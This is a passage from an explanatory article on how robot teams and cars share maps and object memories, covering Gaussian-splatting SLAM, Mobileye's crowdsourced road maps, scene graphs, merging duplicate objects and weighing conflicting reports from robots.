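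Pose graphs are small partly because they leave out the scene. Some newer systems also share a detailed 3D model of it made of Gaussians, which are soft, coloured blobs with a position, size, shape and transparency. Software can combine millions of these to draw a realistic view from any angle, a method called Gaussian splatting.

*A Survey on Collaborative SLAM with 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) describes an approach in which the solver adjusts the Gaussians and the robots' poses together to minimise both the difference between rendered views and camera images and the misalignment between different robots' maps. A false loop closure can therefore distort the scene model as well as the robots' estimated paths.

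These models can be larger than the data used to make them. In tests reported in *TRACE* (2026), sending updates to the Gaussians took more data than sending the original colour and depth images with their poses. The robots were deciding where to look next, so the researchers also tried sending only summaries of what each robot's map would show along different lines of sight. A sparse version of these summaries used over 90 percent less data than sharing the Gaussians. The full version was about a thousand times larger than the sparse one, so it was probably much larger than the map updates too.

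Another way to reduce data is to remove Gaussians that add almost nothing to the picture. *Compact Keyframe-Optimized Multi-Agent Gaussian Splatting SLAM* (2026) does this before a central server joins the maps, and reports up to 85 to 95 percent less data than earlier systems. The server can align the maps using depth images rendered from the Gaussians, so the robots don't have to send any other sensor data, but the alignment is more accurate if they also send small depth images.

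Robots with only one ordinary camera also have to agree on a scale, because a single image doesn't show distance or size. In *Multi-Agent Monocular Dense SLAM With 3D Reconstruction Priors* (2025), each robot uses a neural network trained to reconstruct 3D shapes from pairs of images. The robots send their finished maps and paths to a server, which joins them. *3D Foundation Model-Based Loop Closing for Decentralized Collaborative SLAM* (2026) uses similar networks to find loop closures and keep the robots' maps at the same scale. It doesn't need a server, and the robots don't exchange complete maps.

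### Road maps from millions of journeys

Ordinary cars can build a map together even if they never come within radio range of each other. The driver-assistance company Mobileye (2016) announced such a method, called Road Experience Management (REM). Cameras in customers' cars detect lane markings, kerbs, signs and poles, and the cars upload these objects' positions to a server. The server combines the positions from different journeys into one map, which other cars can download.

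Each car sends only about 10 KB per kilometre. At 40 mph, that averages 0.0014 Mbps, far less than a live list of nearby vehicles requires. Mobileye's *The Why and How of Making HD Maps for Automated Vehicles* gives a total of about 200 MB per car each year, which corresponds to 20,000 kilometres of driving. Swarm-SLAM's robots sent about 200 KB per metre in the car park, 20,000 times as much for the same distance. But they also had to work out where they were without satellite positioning, and their map had to be ready within minutes.

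Repeated journeys also make the map more accurate. If each car places a sign with an independent error of 2 metres, the average of 100 journeys has an error of about 0.2 metres. Errors that all the cars share, such as those from reflected satellite signals, don't average out.

The finished map can help when a car's own cameras can't see the road surface. Mobileye gives the example of lane markings under snow, which a car can still follow if other cars recorded them earlier. The map can't show a child behind a parked truck, because it contains only things that stay in place.

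Signs and lane markings also change, so the server has to detect when one has moved. Mobileye automatically compares each new set of observations with the existing map and updates the map where it detects a change. A single car's observations are weak evidence of a change, because a passing lorry may have hidden the sign.

Suppose cars fail to detect a sign 10 percent of the time when it is there and 99 percent of the time when it is gone, and the prior probability that someone has removed it is 1 in 1,000. After one car fails to detect the sign, the probability that it is gone is about 1 percent. That rises to 49 percent after three failures in a row and 99 percent after five.

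These figures again assume independent errors, but a lorry parked in front of the sign all afternoon could hide it from all five cars, so reports from different days are stronger evidence. Waiting for more reports also delays updates about real changes. Five reports take less than an hour to collect on a road where a contributing car passes every ten minutes, but most of a week on a lane with one such car a day.

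## How do machines share a memory of objects and what they are?

Robots that share a map can share a memory of the objects in it, including what each object is, where it is and which robot last detected it. A robot can then fetch an object that only another robot has detected. In the early 2010s, the European project RoboEarth built an online database where robots could exchange object models and maps. Newer systems let robots search a shared memory in ordinary language. Robots often discard the sensor data behind an entry, as they do when they share finished detections, so a wrong label can stay in the memory and reach the whole team.

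### What an entry contains

Suppose robot A is inspecting an office and passes a fire extinguisher at 9:10. A useful entry for it would contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Position and size | 14.2 m east, 3.1 m north, 0.9 m up; 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 m |
| Label and confidence | Fire extinguisher, 0.87 |
| Embedding | 512 numbers computed from its image |
| Relations | On the corridor wall, near the door of room 12 |
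| Last detected | 9:10, by robot A |

The embedding comes from a neural network such as CLIP, which turns both images and text into lists of numbers. Training makes the list for a picture of a fire extinguisher similar to the list for the words "fire extinguisher". A robot can therefore search for objects that aren't in a predefined set of labels.

The time and source of a detection matter because the scene changes. *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot looking for a mug. Its memory should show that another robot detected the mug on the dining table ten minutes ago, and that a third robot has since updated the same area.

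A scene graph organises such entries by place. The graph in *HoloAgent-0* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has four layers: floors, rooms, views and objects. A view is a camera position with its image, linked to the objects visible from there. Some systems store images without separate objects. Each entry in the shared memory of *InstAgent* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) holds an image, a caption, embeddings of both, the time, and the robot's pose and identity.

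### From camera images to a scene graph

Zhou and colleagues' robots add objects to the graph as they move:

1. A segmentation network outlines each object in the camera image.
2. A second network computes three embeddings, one for the whole image, one for the outlined object and one for the rectangle around it. A weighted average combines them, so the result reflects both the object and its surroundings.
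3. Depth measurements place the object in the 3D map.
4. The software projects the objects already in memory into the current camera view and compares their outlines with the new ones. If two overlap enough, it updates the old entry. If a confident detection matches nothing, it creates a new one.
5. It updates the links between the object, its room, nearby objects and the views that show it.

Some things are poorly suited to a shared memory of objects, so *ROMAN* (Peterson, Jia and colleagues, 2024) leaves out people, who move around, and large flat surfaces such as floors and plain walls.

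Relations between objects come from simple geometry. In *RoboOS-NeXT*, Tan, Chi and colleagues (2025) use seven: on, in, left, right, front, back and near. When a robot moves a mug from a table to a sink, the software updates the mug's pose and recomputes its relations. In *MR-COGraphs*, Gu, Ye and colleagues (2024) link two objects if they are close together and nothing blocks the line between them. They also use a floor map to delete links that pass through a wall.

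### Finding the nearest fire extinguisher

Robot B, which has never been in that corridor, now gets the question "Where is the nearest fire extinguisher?" A language model picks out the object to search for, and the software computes an embedding of the object's name. It compares that embedding with the stored ones by cosine similarity and keeps the best matches. If the request also names a floor or a room, the search can skip the rest of the building.

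Suppose robot B needs an extinguisher and finds two in the shared memory, both recorded by robot A. One is 6 metres away in a straight line but behind a wall, so the route to it is 31 metres long. The other is 14 metres away in a straight line, and the route to it is 16 metres long. Robot B should go to the second, so the software has to compare routes through the map and not just coordinates.

Language models are a poor choice for that last calculation. *Language-Grounded Hierarchical Planning and Execution with Multi-Robot 3D Scene Graphs* (2025) tested several on instructions about a scene graph that combined maps from multiple robots. All of them struggled with spatial relations and with telling regions apart. The paper attributes this to weak numerical reasoning and the amount of scene-graph text in the prompt. Newer models may do better, but ordinary route-planning software already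 gives an exact answer.

### Merging two robots' objects

If robot B has also recorded the extinguisher, the team has two entries for one object. The general procedure for merging them is:

1. Align the two maps, for example with a pose graph.
2. List pairs of objects that are close together and have the same label or similar embeddings.
3. Check whether the proposed pairs are consistent with each other.
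4. Merge the pairs that pass, combining their positions and embeddings and keeping both sources. Leave the others as separate objects.
5. Transfer the duplicates' relations to the merged object and recompute any that have changed.

Machines can also use the objects to align their maps. Gu and colleagues take the rotation from a compass, so only the shift is unknown. Each pair of similar objects gives one possible shift, and the software keeps the shift that merges the most objects.

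Suppose robot A has a sofa, a lamp and a plant at 2, 5 and 9 metres along a wall, and robot B has them at 12, 15 and 19 metres in its own coordinates. Shifting robot B's coordinates by −10 metres merges all three. If robot B has also recorded an identical lamp at 21 metres, matching it to robot A's lamp gives a shift of −16 metres, which merges only one object.

Peterson and colleagues compare distances between objects instead. If a bench and a bin are 3 metres apart in one map, the matching objects in the other map should be about 3 metres apart too, whichever way the robot was facing. For two proposed matches, the basic score is:

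d = | distance in map A − distance in map B |
score = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

They set σ to 0.4 metres and reject a combination when d reaches 0.6 metres. They compare heights separately and combine the score with the similarity of the objects' shapes and embeddings.

Raw embeddings separate objects poorly, because the similarity between two image embeddings is usually above 0.7 even for different objects. Peterson and colleagues therefore rescale the range from 0.85 to 0.95 to run from 0 to 1, so a similarity of 0.88 becomes 0.3 and one of 0.94 becomes 0.9.

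ROMAN helped most when robots had passed the same place in opposite directions, a case in which camera-based matching often fails. A version with up to 60 objects per local map aligned 43 percent of these cases to within 1 metre and 5 degrees. The best image-based method aligned 30 percent, even though the researchers gave it the true scale. On three difficult combinations of robots' recordings, ROMAN's loop closures reduced the average position error from 8.9 to 5.8 metres. On all the robots' recordings, where most paths overlapped in the same direction, the error fell only from 6.5 to 6.0 metres.

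An early system, *Hydra-Multi* by Chang, Hughes and colleagues (2023), shows why the consistency check matters. Its robots send their scene graphs to a control station, which proposes merging two objects when they have the same label and overlapping boxes. The station adds these proposals to the pose graph, where the solver can reject them along with false loop closures. If the solver accepts fewer than half of the proposals, the station undoes all the merges.

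Chang and colleagues tested it in a student residence where many rooms had the same layout and furniture. Up to 80 to 90 percent of the detected loop closures were false. The table gives the share of real objects that had an entry within 2 metres:

| Version | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59% | 65% |
| Without proposed merges | 37% | 54% |
| Without the initial alignment | 24% | 27% |

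The merges therefore did more than remove duplicates. Each accepted pair also gave the solver another measurement of how the two maps fit together.

### Two identical chairs

When two objects look the same, robots have to tell them apart by position. Suppose two identical chairs stand side by side, their centres 0.5 metres apart, and robot A has recorded only the left chair and robot B only the right one. The labels, shapes and embeddings in the two records match almost perfectly, so the only evidence for a second chair is the half-metre difference in position.

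The matching test for bounding boxes also works here. If each robot's position error has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, then:

d² = 0.5² / (0.1² + 0.1²) = 12.5

This is far above the limit of 3.84, so the memory correctly keeps two chairs. If each error is 0.3 metres instead, d² is 0.25/0.18 = 1.4, so the software merges the entries into one chair halfway between the real ones. With equal errors, the robots can tell the chairs apart only if each error is below about 0.18 metres.

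Map alignment errors alone can exceed that. *SlideSLAM* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2024) matched objects to align maps from indoor robots with depth cameras, and its errors ranged from 0.17 to 1.04 metres. Gu and colleagues' alignment error was 0.21 metres in a real three-room test and 0.56 metres in a large simulated home with ordinary position estimates.

A tighter distance limit would keep the two chairs separate, but it would also create duplicates of single objects. Postponing the decision is safer. In *Where Do You Mean?* (2026), each robot keeps similar landmarks as separate hypotheses until further evidence shows whether they are the same object. One image showing both chairs would be enough, because a single chair can't appear in two places at once.

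### How large is the memory?

Suppose a memory holds 500 objects, each with an embedding of 512 numbers of 4 bytes and 40 bytes of geometry:

500 × (512 × 4 + 40) = 1,044,000 bytes ≈ 1.04 MB

Embeddings make up 98 percent of this. Gu and colleagues shrink each one from 512 numbers to 3 with an autoencoder, as CoSDH does with features. One object then takes 22 bytes, including its position, box, label and identifiers. The table scales several formats to 500 objects and shows how long each would take at 1.6 Mbps, the realistic radio rate used earlier:

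| Format | Per object | 500 objects | Time at 1.6 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 2,088 bytes | 1.04 MB | 5.2 s |
| MR-COGraphs, 512 numbers | 531 bytes | 0.27 MB | 1.3 s |
| MR-COGraphs, 3 numbers | 22 bytes | 0.011 MB | 0.06 s |
| ROMAN, 768 numbers | about 6,200 bytes | 3.1 MB | 15.5 s |
| SlideSLAM, indoors | 3,960 bytes | 2.0 MB | 9.9 s |

MR-COGraphs' 512-number format takes up about a quarter as much space as the first example because it stores each number in 1 byte instead of 4.

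ROMAN's figure follows from its published limit of 250 KB for a local map of 40 objects, which is consistent with 775 numbers of 8 bytes per object. Its local maps overlap, so it sends many objects more than once, and it sends up to 25 MB per kilometre of travel. SlideSLAM describes objects with labels and simple shapes, such as boxes and cylinders, instead of embeddings. Its messages are still large because they include every sighting of an object and the robot's movements, and each repeats everything sent before. Liu and colleagues suggest sending only what is new, as MR-COGraphs already does.

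Compression to 3 numbers slightly worsened Gu and colleagues' search results. The share of searches that placed the right object among the five best matches fell by 5 to 10 percentage points in all three test scenes. Each scene had only about 20 searches, so this is a difference of one or two searches per scene. The share that ranked the right object first rose in two scenes and fell in one.

The larger risk is an object unlike those in the training data. An encoder trained on household images restored a pillow's embedding well but badly distorted a panda's. Gu and colleagues suggest that the sender decode each embedding before transmission and send the original if the decoded version differs too much from it.

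### Teams directed by language models

In some recent systems, a language model plans a whole team's work and uses the shared memory to assign tasks to each robot. *RoboOS* (2025) combined memories of places, past events and the robots themselves. Tan and colleagues extended this design in RoboOS-NeXT, which also records each robot's location, skills, battery level and availability.

They tested it on simulated restaurant, supermarket and household tasks that left out physical uncertainty. On simple household tasks, it succeeded 89.2 percent of the time. Without the memory of places, success fell to 24.2 percent and the average task took 58.1 steps instead of 11.6. Without the memory of events, success was 38.3 percent.

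These drops exaggerate the benefit of memory, because they come from disabling part of a system designed around it. A separate baseline with no memory succeeded 81.6 percent of the time on the same single tasks. Memory made a much clearer difference over a sequence of five tasks, where the system with memory succeeded on the last task 87.5 percent of the time and the baseline 4.2 percent.

Memory also caused failures. Tan and colleagues attributed 16 of the 53 failures they examined in the restaurant tests (30.2 percent) to errors in updating or selecting memories. These errors built up over long tasks.

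Luo and colleagues tested InstAgent on 20 real tasks with several robots, and its success rate rose by 15 to 25 percentage points when it could reuse experience from earlier tasks. That gain came from stored procedures for working together, so it doesn't measure the value of the shared observations.

### When a wrong label outlives its evidence

In ROMAN, a robot keeps an object's detailed 3D points only while it is near the object, then reduces them to a position, a few shape measurements and an embedding. Suppose robot A mistakes a red drinks flask for a fire extinguisher and sends this compact entry to robot B, which passes it to robot C. If robot C also gets the entry from robot A, it has two reports of an extinguisher that both come from the same mistaken detection.

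A wrong label can also prevent a correction. Hydra-Multi proposes merging two entries only if their labels match, so a correct entry for the flask would not merge with the one mislabeled as an extinguisher. The memory would then show two objects in the same place.

Even correct entries become wrong when objects move. Hydra-Multi assumes that objects stay still. *TEPA* (2026) studies the same problem in language agents without robot bodies. An agent whose memory keeps every old entry active can do worse after the facts reverse than it would with no memory. To prevent this, TEPA separates active entries from revoked ones. RoboOS-NeXT similarly keeps a permanent log of events but moves or deletes objects in its current scene graph.

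### Weighing confidence, source and age

When reports conflict, the receiver can weigh each one by its confidence and by how reliable its source is. Bezerra and Yamazaki (2026), in *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating*, use this rule:

effective accuracy = 0.5 + (confidence − 0.5) × reliability

Suppose robot A reports with confidence 0.9 that an extinguisher is in its place, but robot A's reliability is only 0.5. Robot B, whose reliability is 1, reports with confidence 0.8 that the extinguisher is missing. Adjusting each confidence for reliability gives effective accuracies of 0.7 and 0.8. Starting from even odds, the odds that the extinguisher is there are (0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.8) = 0.58, a probability of 37 percent. Without the reliability scores, the probability would be 69 percent and the robots would reach the opposite conclusion.

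Bezerra and Yamazaki tested four fairly small language models on 350 generated scenarios with conflicting, outdated and corrected reports. The weaker models often failed to connect their answer to the right object. Accuracy rose and fell as reports arrived, so testing only the final answers would miss many temporary errors. Removing the relations between objects lowered accuracy by 15.3 percentage points in scenarios that depended on those relations. However, a structured list with the same information worked better than a graph, so the relations matter more than the format.

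The right expiry time depends on the object. If a mug stays in one place for an hour on average, and is equally likely to move at any moment, the probability that it is still there after t hours is e⁻ᵗ, which is 85 percent after ten minutes but 5 percent after three hours. For a fire extinguisher that stays in place for a year on average, the probability is still 92 percent after a month. A machine has to count the elapsed time from when the object was observed, not from when the message arrived.

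A record of sources prevents double counting. In *Where Do You Mean?*, each robot keeps a ledger of the observations and messages it has already used, so a repeated or reworded report adds nothing. If a robot's camera turns out to be faulty, the team can also find and recheck all entries from that robot. Bezerra and Yamazaki's test without source information also removed the reliability scores, so it can't isolate the effect of source information.

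### Keeping the picture and looking again

None of these measures can correct the label of the flask mistaken for an extinguisher, because that takes evidence about the object's appearance. A stored image lets a person or a better model check the label later, but at 20 KB each, images of 500 objects would need 10 MB, about ten times as much as the embeddings. Robots could store the images locally and send one only when a teammate asks for it.

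*Industrial ReMEmbR* (2026) describes a warehouse system that keeps the numbers a vision network computed from each scene. A language model can later use them to answer new questions about the scene, and can also compare a robot's latest memory with what other robots recorded in the same aisle shortly before.

The most direct remedy is to look again before acting. In HoloAgent-0, a vision-language model first checks the stored views of the most likely candidate objects. If the check fails, the robot turns to collect new images, searches them and reports the failed candidate so that the system can update its memory. If it still finds nothing, it explores further.

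Zhou and colleagues' tests support checking candidate matches with a vision-language model. In simulated homes, an earlier system with a similar layered memory reached its goal 72.1 percent of the time by matching embeddings alone, and 80.8 percent of the time when a vision-language model checked the candidates. HoloAgent-0 reached its goal 82.6 percent of the time. In real apartments, it stopped within a metre of the goal 97.7 percent of the time, compared with 92.0 percent for the earlier system. Both apartment percentages fit a test of 87 goals, so the difference is probably five goals.

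Those figures measure navigation by single robots. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated coordination between robots but did not measure how well it worked. A direct test of shared memory would be to plant a wrong label in one robot's entries and count how many teammates act on it before one of them corrects it.

A second robot's observation is also weaker evidence if every robot runs the same network. If that network misclassifies the flask as an extinguisher from the front, a teammate viewing it from the same spot will probably repeat the error. A view from another side, or a check by a different model, is more likely to reveal the error.
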